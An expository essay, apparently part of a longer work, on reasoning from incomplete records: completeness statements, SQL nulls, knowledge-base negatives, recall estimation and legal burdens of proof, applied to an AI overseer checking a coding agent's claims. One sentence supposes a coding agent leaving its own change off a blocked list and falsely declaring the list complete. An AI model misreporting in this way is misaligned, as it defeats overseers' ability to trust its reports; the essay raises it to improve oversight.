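Unlike an access list, most records only describe things that happen elsewhere, and can omit some of them. Database researchers work out what an incomplete record still establishes by considering every way of filling its gaps. An answer is certain if it holds in every complete database compatible with the incomplete one, and possible if it holds in at least one.

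The register that covers changes 101 to 104 lists approvals for 101 and 103. If its entries are correct but some approvals may be missing, the complete register could be any of four, since 102 and 104 may each have been approved or not.

| Approvals missing from the register | Changes with approval | Changes without approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101, 103 | 102, 104 |
| 102 | 101, 102, 103 | 104 |
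| 104 | 101, 103, 104 | 102 |
| 102 and 104 | 101, 102, 103, 104 | None |

Changes 101 and 103 have approval in every row, so they are certain answers to "which changes have approval?" The question "which changes lack approval?" has no certain answers, because no change lacks approval in every row. Changes 102 and 104 are only possible answers. *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements* (Darari, Razniewski and Nutt, 2014) gives the general rule for data on the web. A query for positive facts returns exactly the certain answers, because new records can add to its results but never remove any. Under the open-world assumption, a query with a negation has no certain answers.

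We can sometimes still answer "no" by using other knowledge about the world. If every change has exactly one approver and the register names Priya for change 101, then Omar did not approve it. But we can't use a rule like that to answer the same question about change 102, because the register has no entry for it.

### Blanks in SQL

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, handles missing values in a way that goes back to Codd, according to *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (2022). In 1979 he introduced a special value, NULL, for missing values and a third truth value, "unknown". This helps only when an existing row has a blank, such as an approval without an approver's name. A row that is missing entirely has no field that could be marked NULL.

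When a table contains blanks, SQL can return answers that aren't certain and miss others that are, according to research cited in *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020). Suppose the company's list of blocked changes has one row, and its change number is blank. A NOT EXISTS query for changes with no matching block can return change 102, although the blank may stand for 102. SQL evaluates the comparison as "unknown", doesn't count that as a match, and so treats 102 as not blocked. The same query written with NOT IN returns no changes at all.

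In *Time to Move on*, Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026) propose abolishing both NULL and the third truth value. They report that ordinary true-or-false logic gives the same results on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks. The change would make SQL less confusing, but an overseer would still need to know where the register has gaps.

### Closing part of a source

Local closure means applying the closed-world rule only to questions the source is known to answer completely. *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (Motro, 1986) proposed that databases store this knowledge alongside their data. A music database might hold every recording on the CBS label but only some from other labels. A user who asks for all recordings of Beethoven would get a list that is complete only for CBS. If a search for a CBS recording finds nothing, the system can report that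 no such recording exists.

In 1989 Motro extended the idea to validity, which means that the facts in the record are true. An overseer relies on the approval register's validity when it lists an approval and on its completeness when it lists none. The overseer may have good reason to trust only one of these. If only the head of security can write to the register, nobody else can enter a false approval, but the head of security can still forget to enter a real one.

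A completeness statement can be limited to a particular scope and time. Darari and colleagues write one as Compl(P₁ | P₂), which means that the source contains every fact of kind P₁ that meets condition P₂. Such a statement rules out some ways of filling the gaps. Suppose changes 101 and 102 belong to the Payments team, 103 and 104 belong to the Search team, and the register is complete for Payments approvals. An approval for 102 can't be missing from the register, so the second and fourth rows of the table are ruled out. Change 102 lacks approval in both remaining rows, so it is now a certain answer, but change 104 is still unsettled.

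### One register, several questions

Suppose the company's head of security states on 1 December that the register contains every security approval given to a Payments change from 1 January to 30 November 2026. The team wrote change 102 in March 2026. The overseer asks the questions below and finds no entry for any of them.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Payments change 102 get approval by 30 November? | No |
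| Did Search change 104 get approval by 30 November? | Unknown |
| Did an older Payments change get approval in 2025? | Unknown |
| Has change 102 got approval since 30 November? | Unknown |
| Did the security team refuse to approve change 102? | Unknown |

The last answer is "unknown" because the register lists approvals and not refusals. The answer for Search is "unknown" even though the register contains the Search approval for 103. Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues describe a similar case in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, where each county keeps a database of its car owners. The Bronx database is complete for the Bronx, but it also keeps records for a while about people who have moved to Queens, so finding some Queens owners in it doesn't show that it lists them all.

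The overseer also has to know that its question falls within the scope. Denecker and colleagues describe a university phone list that is complete only for the computer science department. If the list doesn't give a particular number for Bart Delvaux, who belongs to that department, the number isn't his, but if it doesn't give that number for Lien Desmet, a philosopher, whether it is hers is unknown. Similarly, if the overseer can't find out which team owns a change, the change's absence from a register that is complete for Payments doesn't show that it lacks approval.

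Computing every certain answer from such statements can take far too long, so Denecker and colleagues developed faster methods that may miss some certain answers but never add false ones. An overseer using these methods would sometimes answer "unknown" when "no" was justified (under-closure), but the methods would never cause over-closure.

### Joining two tables

Suppose the overseer wants to know which Payments changes went live between January and November 2026 without approval. It takes the deployment log, which is complete for those months, and removes every change with an entry in the approval register. Change 88 went live on 5 January and has no entry, so it stays on the list. But somebody may have approved it in December 2025, which the completeness statement doesn't cover. The overseer can avoid this by asking only about changes written in 2026, because nobody can approve a change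 before it exists.

Alon Levy's *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996) gives a general test for such cases. The answer to a query is complete exactly when adding the records that might be missing could not change it. The second query passes this test, but the first fails because a missing approval from December 2025 would remove change 88 from the list.

Levy's (1999) patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, applies the test to films. The database lists every Oscar and every film now showing in New York, but its table of films and directors is complete only from 1960. A list of the films now showing, with their directors, may be incomplete, because a cinema could be showing a film from 1950 that the table lacks. A list of directors whose films have won Oscars since 1965 is complete. The patent also calls the list of directors who have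 won an Oscar, but none since 1965, complete. This seems to be a mistake, because a director who won only in 1950 will be missing if the table lacks the winning film. The complete records since 1965 guarantee only that every director on the list belongs there.

Darari and colleagues separate the guarantee that every answer is correct from the guarantee that no answer is missing. Suppose an overseer lists the deployed changes that lack approval. If the approval register records every approval for the changes in the deployment log, but the log has gaps, every change on the list lacks approval, though the list may miss others. If the log is complete but the register has gaps, the list includes every unapproved change but may also include approved ones. The overseer can act on the first list immediately, but with the second it should ask about each change before accusing anyone.

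### How an update destroys completeness

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planning agent that keeps track of what it has fully observed. The agent runs commands on a UNIX computer, including one that lists every file in a folder. After running that command, it stores the file names and a separate note that the list is complete. When asked about a file that isn't in its records, it answers "false" if a note covers the folder and "unknown" otherwise.

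On a set of 22 problems, 9 of which had no solution, the agent executed 55 steps with these notes and 724 without them, because without them it kept searching for things it could have known weren't there. An overseer that never concludes something is absent would waste effort in the same way.

The agent could also lose completeness. Suppose it knows the length of every file in a folder. If it compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length. Golden and colleagues call this information loss. If a new file of unknown length arrives, the agent no longer knows every length, which they call domain growth. Moving a file out of the folder doesn't affect completeness, because the agent still knows the lengths of the files that remain.

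The approval register's domain could grow without anyone editing the register. Suppose change 104 moves from Search to Payments in a reorganisation, and Search used to approve changes by email. The register may now lack an approval for a Payments change, so the overseer can no longer safely rely on the old completeness statement. It can look for 104's approval in Search's emails or exclude transferred changes from the statement. It can still keep its "no" for change 102. Belardinelli and colleagues include such shifts in their test of language models by changing the set of complete predicates between turns.

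A database is also temporarily incomplete during a long update, as Levy notes. If the company loads November's approvals overnight, an overseer that checks the register halfway through may reject approved changes.

### Who says the register is complete?

An overseer may be unable to check a claim that a source is complete. "The register contains every Payments approval" means that no Payments approval exists outside the register, which reading the register can't prove. The coding agent's claim (b), that no other service calls the function, has the same form. A completeness claim could also be deliberately false. If the coding agent maintained the list of blocked changes, it could leave its own change off and declare the list complete.

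Completeness statements still require trust, but they let the overseer check one claim and then use it for thousands of questions. Denecker and colleagues also note that knowledge about where a database is complete often lasts longer than the data in it. The person who vouches for the statement should control how facts enter the source and should not be the claimant. Razniewski and colleagues mention universities, where nobody becomes a student without formally signing up. A registrar can therefore vouch for the list of students. Similarly, the head of security can vouch for the approvals if every approval has to pass through that office.

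For a source to be complete, the kind of fact it covers must also be well defined. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies, which included the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks and eating chocolate count. No list of his hobbies could be complete, because they are not a fixed set. For the same reason, the head of security could vouch that a list of signed objections to a change is complete, but not that a list of concerns about it is.

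### Estimating how much is missing

The overseer can also test the register against records that the head of security doesn't control. Suppose it draws 60 Payments approvals at random from the minutes of review meetings. A single approval missing from the register would prove the register incomplete. Finding all 60 wouldn't prove it complete, because that would require checking every approval. But if the register lacked 5% of such approvals, a sample of this size would reveal a gap about 95% of the time. Detecting a 1% gap as reliably would take a sample of about 300.

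A source's recall is the share of all true facts that appear in it, so a complete source has a recall of 1. Recall is easy to calculate if the overseer knows how many facts there should be. If the security team's invoices show 240 approvals and the register has 228 of them, the register's recall is 0.95.

If nobody knows the total, the overseer can estimate it with a method that biologists use to count fish. In the example from Razniewski and colleagues, a biologist catches 7 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish in a second catch have marks. If the 7 marked fish are 40% of the population, the pond holds about 17 fish, which is close to the true number of 18.

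For the approvals, the register is the first catch and a separate search of emails is the second. Suppose the register has 180 entries and the search finds 50 approvals, 45 of which are in the register. The register's estimated recall is then 90%, which puts the total at about 200 approvals. This estimate assumes that an approval is equally likely to appear in the emails whether or not it is in the register. If another 40 approvals were given by phone and recorded in neither source, the true total would be 240 and the register's recall only 75%.

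Another method estimates the total number of items from those that turn up only once. If a knowledge base lists D items of some kind, and f₁ items appear exactly once in a sample of n recent contributions, the estimated total is D/(1 − f₁/n). Many single appearances suggest that contributors are still finding new items. Razniewski and colleagues report that such estimators converged on the true number for 5 of the 8 kinds of item tested in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. They caution that these experiments are hard to judge because researchers seldom know the true number.

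An estimate of recall is still useful when the register is incomplete, because it gives the overseer a detection rate. If the prior probability of approval is 0.5 and the search finds everything in the register, a missing entry lowers that probability to 0.09 when recall is 0.9, and to 0.20 when it is 0.75. These figures assume that the register is as likely to hold this approval as any other, but its recall may be much lower for a team that is careless about recording approvals than for the company as a whole.

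### What should accompany a missing entry

If the overseer receives only "no approval found", it can't tell whether to answer "no" or "unknown". It also needs to know the scope of the search, the date up to which the source is complete, and who vouches for that. For change 102, the message could read, "No approval in the Payments register, which the head of security states is complete from 1 January to 30 November 2026." Darari and colleagues suggest putting timestamps on completeness statements because the data may change after someone makes the statement. Golden and colleagues' agent gave its notes expiry times.

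Information about what a source is complete for is easy to lose when one system summarises results for another. Motro stored completeness statements as extra rows in the tables they described, so that each query carried them into its result. If a query removed a column that a statement depended on, it had to discard the statement too. For example, a list of approved changes that doesn't show which team owns each one can't be marked "complete for Payments", because a reader couldn't tell which missing changes the statement covers. An AI model that shortens "no approval in the Payments register" to "no approval" loses this information, and the next overseer may reject a Search change whose approval is in somebody's email.

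## How do systems that complete knowledge bases learn what is false?

A company can ask its head of security to vouch that an approval register is complete, but nobody can vouch for most large knowledge bases in this way. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a collection of machine-readable facts about the real world. Each fact links two things by a relation, as in "Leonard Nimoy starred in Star Trek". A search engine may use a knowledge base to answer "dylan protest songs" with a list of songs instead of web pages. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reports that Freebase, a large public knowledge base, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it, even though the entry was mandatory.

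Researchers have built programs that predict missing facts from recorded ones. If a knowledge base lists Spock as a Star Trek character, and connects Obi-Wan Kenobi to Star Wars much as it connects Spock to Star Trek, a program can predict that Obi-Wan is a Star Wars character.

To learn what is false, a program needs false examples as well as true ones, because otherwise it could get every example right by calling everything true. But knowledge bases rarely record that a statement is false. Freebase's 40 million entities and 35,000 relations allow more than 10¹⁹ possible facts, of which it recorded about 637 million. Developers therefore have to create the false examples, and each way of doing so involves a guess about whether missing facts are false or just unrecorded. An AI overseer that learns to judge claims from a company's past records depends on the same guess.

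### Making false facts at random

TransE, a model that Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers. For each recorded fact, training adjusts the numbers so that the subject's list plus the relation's list comes close to the object's list. To make a false statement, the training program takes a recorded fact and replaces its subject or object with a random entity. "Nimoy starred in Star Trek" might become "Nimoy starred in Belgium". The model learns to score the recorded fact above the altered one by a set margin.

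A random replacement rarely produces a true statement, because nearly all possible statements are false. Suppose a company's login service could call any of 200 other services. It calls 10 of them, but the record lists only 6. A service chosen at random from the 194 unlisted ones has about a 2% chance of being one of the 4 missing from the record.

Most of these negatives are too easy, though. A model can learn that nobody stars in Belgium without learning who stars in which film. A developer who wants harder examples might choose replacements that resemble the recorded services, but the more plausible a "false" example looks, the more likely it is to be true but unrecorded. If the 4 missing calls are among 20 such examples, a fifth of the "false" examples are true.

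Some negatives follow from general rules, such as that no song is also an album, so a system can derive them without guessing whether a missing fact is false. But applying a rule can still rely on the closed-world assumption. Weikum and colleagues imagine a database entry saying that Jeff Bezos won a Grammy. A person must be a musician to win one, and the knowledge base lists Bezos as a businessperson and a billionaire but not as a musician, so the entry is probably wrong. This inference is sensible, but it depends on the list of Bezos's occupations being complete.

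### When one recorded value counts as all of them

Google's Knowledge Vault, which Xin Luna Dong and colleagues described in 2014, extracted claims from web pages and labeled them as training examples by comparing them with Freebase. A claim counted as true if Freebase listed it, and as false if Freebase listed only other values for the same subject and relation. If Freebase listed no value, the developers left the claim out of the training data. For example, an extracted claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya would be labeled false if Freebase gave Honolulu as his birthplace, but left out if Freebase gave no birthplace.

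Dong and colleagues called this the local closed-world assumption. It relies only on the presence of one value as evidence that no others are missing, whereas closing part of a source based on a completeness statement relies on someone vouching that the part is complete.

In *AMIE* (2013), Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues used the same idea to judge rules that a program finds in a knowledge base, such as "a mother's husband is the father of her child". They named it the partial completeness assumption, which says that if the knowledge base contains one value for a subject and relation, it contains all of them. A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that count as true, and the assumption changes which predictions are included.

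Suppose a rule predicts that people were born in the same country as their eldest sibling, and it makes 100 predictions.

| What the knowledge base lists | Predictions | Standard confidence | Partial-completeness confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted country | 40 | True | True |
| A different country | 30 | False | False |
| No country of birth | 30 | False | Left out |

The rule's standard confidence is 40/100, or 0.40, and its partial-completeness confidence is 40/70, or 0.57. Standard confidence penalises the rule for predicting anything new, even though the rule's purpose is to make new predictions.

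For countries of birth, 0.57 is the better estimate, because a person has only one. But it is accurate only if the rule works as well for the 30 people with no recorded country as for the other 70. If the rule is right for only 9 of those 30, perhaps because people with incomplete records moved more often, it is right for 49 of the 100 people overall.

The assumption fails for relations with several values. If a knowledge base lists one of a couple's three children, the other two are treated as false. Galárraga and colleagues partly allow for this by measuring a relation's functionality, which is its number of different subjects divided by its number of facts. It equals 1 when every subject has a single value. If the inverse relation scores higher, they use it instead, so "directed" becomes "is directed by".

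This doesn't solve the problem for families. Suppose a knowledge base holds 1,000 parent–child facts about 400 parents and 900 children. Functionality is 0.4 if the parent is the subject and 0.9 if the child is, so the program would treat these as facts about the child and assume that a child with one recorded parent has no other. The rule that the spouse of a child's parent is also the child's parent only makes predictions about children who already have a recorded parent, so the program would count every missing second parent as false. The new confidence measure would therefore give this rule the same score as the old one.

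Galárraga and colleagues argue that the assumption is still reasonable for a knowledge base drawn from a single source, because such a source usually gives either all of an entity's values or none. That may be true of a cast list that someone copied in full. The assumption would work poorly for an approval register in which some changes need two approvers, since an entry naming Priya is weak evidence of whether Omar also approved.

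They ran the program on an old edition of a knowledge base, checked its predictions against a newer edition, and looked up samples of the remaining predictions on Wikipedia. This test was sound because it didn't treat unrecorded predictions as false. They report that partial-completeness confidence picked out much more productive rules than the alternatives did.

Gaps in a knowledge base can also produce rules that are plainly wrong. Pellissier Tanon, Stepanova and colleagues (2017) give the example "hockey players do not have children", which a program might learn if editors record players' teams and goals but seldom their families. They propose using information about where the knowledge base is complete to judge rules.

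### Correcting for what goes unrecorded

Another approach leaves the unrecorded examples unlabelled and estimates how many of them are true. This is positive-unlabelled learning, and Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gave it a simple formula. They start by training an ordinary model to predict whether a fact is recorded, which is easy because every example has a known answer. Let g be the probability it gives, and let c be the record's recall, the share of true facts it contains. If false facts never enter the record, and every true fact has the same chance c of entering it, then

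P(true) = g / c

Suppose the record contains 40% of true statements, and the model assigns a certain kind of statement a 0.30 probability of being recorded. The probability that such a statement is true is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Of 100 such statements, 75 are true, and 30 of those are recorded.

An overseer usually wants the probability that a fact is true, given that it is unrecorded. In this example, 45 of the 70 unrecorded facts are true, a probability of 0.64. The formula for an empty search gives the same answer, with a prior of 0.75, a detection rate of 0.40 and no false support.

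Treating unrecorded facts as false does little harm if the overseer only needs to rank claims, because dividing every score by the same c (the share of true facts that are recorded) leaves their order unchanged. It does great harm if the overseer accepts only claims that score above 0.5. If c is 0.40, an accurate model of what is recorded never gives a score above 0.40, even to a fact that is certainly true, so the overseer would reject everything. The right cut-off is half of c, or 0.20.

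Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over recorded facts that the model hasn't trained on. In a demonstration with 500 true and 1,000 false examples, they labelled a fifth of the true ones and got an estimate of 0.193, against a real value of 0.2. But the derivation assumes that anything that looks like a recorded fact is certainly true. If every fact in the record were of the kind above, g would average 0.30, and the overseer would take this as c and conclude that all such facts are true, when a quarter are false. It is safer to estimate recall from an independent sample, such as approvals in meeting minutes.

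### Are the recorded facts a random sample?

The formula also requires every true fact to be equally likely to be recorded, which is rarely the case. Suppose half of all true facts concern well-documented subjects and half concern obscure ones, and the record contains 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. The overall share is still 40%. Take one claim about each kind of subject, each with a 0.75 probability of being true.

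| | Well-documented subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of truth | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability of being recorded | 0.525 | 0.075 |
| Estimate using the overall share of 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.19 |

An overseer who sees 1.31 can tell that something is wrong, because no probability can exceed 1. But 0.19 looks like an ordinary probability, so an overseer would reject the claim. The ranking is no longer reliable either, since two equally likely claims now get very different values.

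An overseer can test the condition by measuring recall separately for each kind of subject. If the register contains 45 of 50 known approvals for the Payments team but only 20 of 50 for the Search team, the overseer should use a recall of 0.9 for Payments and 0.4 for Search. Recall may still vary within a team, since one careless manager in Payments could account for most of its missing approvals.

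A true fact's propensity score is the chance that it gets recorded. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing methods for biased records must either estimate these scores or make overly restrictive assumptions about how facts get recorded. It proposes a more general assumption, but some assumption is unavoidable. A record that lists few approvals for Search could come from careful approvers who refuse most changes or from careless ones who forget to write approvals down, and no one can tell which from the record alone.

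### A small probability instead of zero

Many automatically built knowledge bases attach a probability to each fact, because software often can't extract facts from text with certainty. Any fact that isn't listed gets a probability of zero. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016), in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, argue that this is wrong because these systems discard facts with fairly low estimated probabilities. In NELL, a knowledge base built by reading the web, 99% of the stored facts had a probability above 0.91. Keeping every fact isn't practical, since storing the probability that any two people are siblings, for every pair among 7 billion people, would take 196 exabytes, about a hundred times Google's estimated capacity at the time.

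Assigning a claim zero probability also prevents learning. Under Bayes' rule, a claim with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives, yet these systems keep adding facts to which they had previously assigned zero probability. One missing fact can also give a good rule a score of zero. Suppose a rule predicts that couples who appear in the same film are co-stars, and the knowledge base doesn't list two such actors as a couple. The rule then gives their co-starring a probability of zero. If the training data includes their co-starring as a known fact, the rule's total score is also zero, because the score is the product of the probabilities of all the known facts.

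Ceylan and colleagues instead let the probability of each unlisted fact lie anywhere between 0 and a threshold λ, so the answer to a question becomes a range. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) explains that, for questions without negation, the bottom of the range is the closed-world answer and the top comes from giving every unlisted fact the probability λ. On part of NELL, the closed-world probability was zero both that the actor Robert Pattinson had worked for the director Catherine Hardwicke and that he had worked for any director. With λ at 0.3, the upper limits were 0.51 and 0.82, so the broader claim was correctly treated as easier to satisfy.

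The coding agent's claim (b) is that no other service calls the function it plans to delete. Suppose the overseer hasn't searched the code of 20 services, and each has at most a 1% chance of calling the function, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them calls it is between 0 and 0.18, so the probability that the claim is true is between 0.82 and 1. The closed-world rule gives 1, the value in that range most favourable to the agent.

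The usefulness of the range depends on λ. If each unsearched service could have up to a 30% chance of calling the function, the probability of the claim would lie between 0.0008 and 1, which is too wide to help the overseer. Ceylan and colleagues take λ from the system's own cut-off, which makes sense for facts that the system examined and discarded. But an approval given by phone never reached the system, so its absence from the database doesn't show that its probability is below the cut-off. The method also assumes a fixed list of things that facts can be about. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) extends it to infinitely many possible facts, which could include facts about a service the overseer hasn't been told about.

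### How unrecorded truths distort test scores

Gaps also affect how researchers evaluate these systems. The usual test hides some recorded facts and checks whether the program can predict them. Any other prediction that isn't in the knowledge base counts as a mistake, even if it is true.

*Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (Safavi, Koutra and Meij, 2020) tested whether programs' confidence could be trusted. A program is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In tests that counted unrecorded facts as false, standard adjustments brought four programs' confidence to within one or two percentage points of their accuracy. The researchers then took predictions that the programs had made with at least 80% confidence but that weren't in the knowledge base, and paid five people to check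 each one against Wikipedia and Wikidata. After the same adjustments, only 55% of the predictions were true, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 30 points.

The programs were overconfident. One assigned a 96% probability to the claim that the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto was the architect of a Mario video game. But the closed-world test would also have been wrong, counting every one of these predictions as false when more than half were true. Safavi and colleagues partly attribute the discrepancy to the adjustments, which had also used unrecorded facts as false examples. In addition, every question in the closed-world test had a right answer on record, whereas a question about something unrecorded may have no right answer.

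Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, examined the scores that researchers use to compare programs. A common one averages the points for each correct answer, giving 1 point if the program ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/5 if fifth. The ranking leaves out other answers already recorded as correct. Asked which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics, one program put both of the hidden answers, swimming and sailing, in fifth place and so scored 0.20. But the four sports ranked above them, including boxing and water polo, were also in the 1956 Games and were missing from the knowledge base. After the researchers added the missing answers they found, the score rose to 0.82.

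They also worked out how gaps affect the score in general. Suppose a question has N true answers outside the training data, a share β of them is missing from the record, and the program recognises a share ℓ of them. If answers go missing at random, the expected score is roughly

[ln(ℓβ(N + 2)) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)]

With 43 true answers and 35% of them missing from the record, a program that recognises 70% of true answers scores about 0.19, and a perfect one scores about 0.22. On a complete record, the perfect program would score 1. With differences this small, chance can easily put the worse program ahead. To keep that risk below 5%, researchers would need at least 1,140 questions to compare programs that recognise 70% and 75% of true answers, and 28,500 to compare 70% with 71%. In an experiment on a fully known artificial family tree, some versions of one program beat another program on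 the full set of facts but scored below it after the researchers hid a quarter of them.

Adding more test questions doesn't help if the facts missing from the record aren't missing at random. A program especially good at finding facts the record lacks will rank them above the recorded answers and lose points for it. The test then favours programs that miss the same facts as the record.

The problem persists in recent work. In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) asked a program which places are in Quebec, with the town of Rosemère as the hidden answer. Rosemère ranked 146th. Removing the places above it that were already recorded as being in Quebec moved it up to 9th, but 7 of the 8 places still above it were also in Quebec, so it should have ranked 2nd. They propose a new score that can penalise lower rankings less and give more weight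 to rarely documented subjects. When they repeated the family-tree test with ten versions of two programs, the new score kept the programs in much the same order after a quarter of the facts were hidden, while the usual scores often didn't. However, an artificial family tree is much tidier than Freebase, and its facts were hidden deliberately.

Moon and colleagues also found that programs do much worse on rarely documented subjects, which ordinary averages hide. On a test set drawn from Freebase, the program TuckER outscored another, pLogicNet, 0.353 to 0.324. With the strongest weighting towards rare subjects and relations, both scores fell sharply and pLogicNet led, 0.110 to 0.098. The researchers note that people in drug discovery usually care most about rare diseases and little-studied genes.

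### An overseer trained on the register

Suppose the company trains an overseer to judge agents' claims that a change has approval. The company labels each past claim "true" if the register lists the approval and "false" otherwise. For both the Payments and Search teams, 90% of these claims are actually true. The register contains 95% of Payments approvals but only 50% of Search approvals, because Search often approves changes by email. For simplicity, the overseer knows only which team made each change.

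The system learns to assign a 0.86 probability of being true to claims from Payments and 0.45 to claims from Search. If it accepts claims with a probability above 0.5, it accepts everything from Payments and rejects everything from Search, although agents on both teams are equally truthful.

Testing the overseer against the register wouldn't reveal the mistake. If half the claims come from each team, the trained overseer agrees with the register 70% of the time, while one that accepts every claim agrees only 65% of the time. The company would therefore choose the trained overseer, even though it is correct only 50% of the time and the one that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time.

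Claims about anything new are affected most. A team formed last month may have given many approvals before anyone showed it how to record them in the register, and each unrecorded approval would train the overseer to reject that team's claims. If the company later uses the overseer's verdicts as training labels, the mistake will persist even after the missing approvals are added to the register.

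Checking a few unrecorded claims by hand would expose the problem. The overseer learned to treat Search claims as false when the register didn't list them. If the company asked the security team about 50 of those claims, about 41 would turn out to be true.

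## How do courts decide when a claim is not proved?

The company in the last example can ask its security team which changes had approval. A court often has nobody left to ask, but it still must decide whether a defendant has to pay. If it answered "unknown", the defendant would keep the money, so the court would in effect decide for the defendant. Courts therefore use the burden of proof to decide who loses.

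*Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) describes an English case about the death of a 10-year-old girl. The judge put the probability of suicide at about 10%, of an accident at 45%, and of an act by a member of her family at 45%. The local authority had to show that a family member had more likely than not caused the death, so it lost. But the judge also made a finding that none of the family members in the case was responsible for the death.

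That declaration follows what English lawyers call the binary method. The court treats a fact as having happened if a party proves it, and as not having happened otherwise. This closed-world rule ends the dispute, but here it meant the court treated something with a 45% chance of having happened as if it had not.

### Producing evidence and persuading the court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue, and a party that offers none loses that issue without further argument. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the court is still in doubt after hearing all the evidence.

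In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor illustrate the two burdens with a contract. The plaintiff must produce evidence of an offer and of the defendant's acceptance, and must persuade the court that both happened. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she takes on both burdens for that claim. If she produces no evidence, the judge must rule that she was sane. If she produces some but the evidence is evenly balanced, she still loses.

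In a murder trial, the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuading the court can fall on different sides. An accused who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, because the prosecution can't be expected to rule out every possible excuse in advance. The prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defence.

A standard of proof is how convinced a court must be to find a claim proved. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem*, list three American standards: "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) in most civil cases, "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal cases, and occasionally "clear and convincing evidence". If the evidence makes it 80% likely that a man burned down a warehouse, the owner can win damages from him, but a criminal court should acquit him of arson.

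Under a rebuttable presumption, a court must assume one fact once a party proves another, unless the other side disproves it. For example, many courts presume that a correctly addressed letter arrived if the sender proves that they mailed it. The addressee then has to bring evidence that it didn't arrive, and merely asking how the sender knows it did isn't enough. An overseer could similarly presume that a change passed its tests if the test server issued a certificate for it.

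### How sure is sure enough?

The standard can be worked out from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which means

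p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the usual civil standard. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 0.9.

The threshold of proof depends only on the ratio between the harms of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that courts often justify the strict criminal standard by the high stakes for the accused, although wrongly acquitting a murderer also has high stakes. Multiplying both harms by 100 leaves the threshold unchanged. A change to the login system therefore needs stronger proof if letting in a bad change would do much more harm than keeping out a good one, not just because the login system is important.

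An overseer can often ask for more evidence instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, whereas a court has usually exhausted that option by the time it gives judgment. Suppose a wrong acceptance carries a loss of 9, a wrong rejection a loss of 1, and a check that settles the question a loss of 0.2. If the claim has a 0.85 probability of being true, accepting it has an expected loss of 1.35 and rejecting it 0.85, so checking is much the best choice. The same is true, though by a smaller margin near the limits, for any probability between 0.2 and about 0.98.

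Some judges object to assigning probabilities to past events. In a 2013 appeal, Lord Justice Toulson said that nobody can properly speak of a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it hasn't. Hunt and Mostyn reply that the number measures how strongly the judge believes it happened. Mostyn is hardly neutral, because the appeal courts' criticism covers his own reasoning as a judge, but the reply seems right. A doctor can sensibly say there is a 25% chance that a patient has a disease, even though the patient either has it or doesn't.

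### How the standard changes behaviour

Kaplow's deeper objection is that the threshold is set as if the cases that reach court were fixed, when people know the rules and act on them long before any trial. If courts hold people liable on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless or useful acts that could be mistaken for harmful ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued. The best standard depends on how many people would change their behaviour and on the resulting benefits and harms, which the probability that a particular defendant is liable doesn't measure.

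Even that probability depends on the mix of cases that reach court. In one of Kaplow's examples, evidence of a certain strength appears in 10% of cases about harmful acts and 5% of cases about harmless ones. If the court hears 100 cases of each kind, 10 of the 15 cases with this evidence involve harm, or 67%. If deterrence cuts the harmful cases to 20, only 2 of the 7 cases with this evidence involve harm, or 29%, although the evidence is just as strong.

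A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful convictions. Suppose there are 100 crimes a year, all are investigated, and 4% of the investigations end with an innocent person convicted. A stricter standard might halve this rate to 2%, but if it also weakened deterrence and crime rose to 300 a year, the number of innocent people convicted would rise from 4 to 6.

Kaplow treats licences, drug approvals and other permissions for future conduct separately. In these cases, the decision determines whether the act happens, so it makes sense to weigh the probability of harm against the advantages and disadvantages. Deciding whether to accept a code change is much more like approving a drug than punishing a crime, so the threshold is a reasonable starting point for an overseer. But if coding agents learn which claims are accepted, they may stop proposing good changes that are hard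 to prove, and Kaplow's objection applies again.

### Who should carry the burden?

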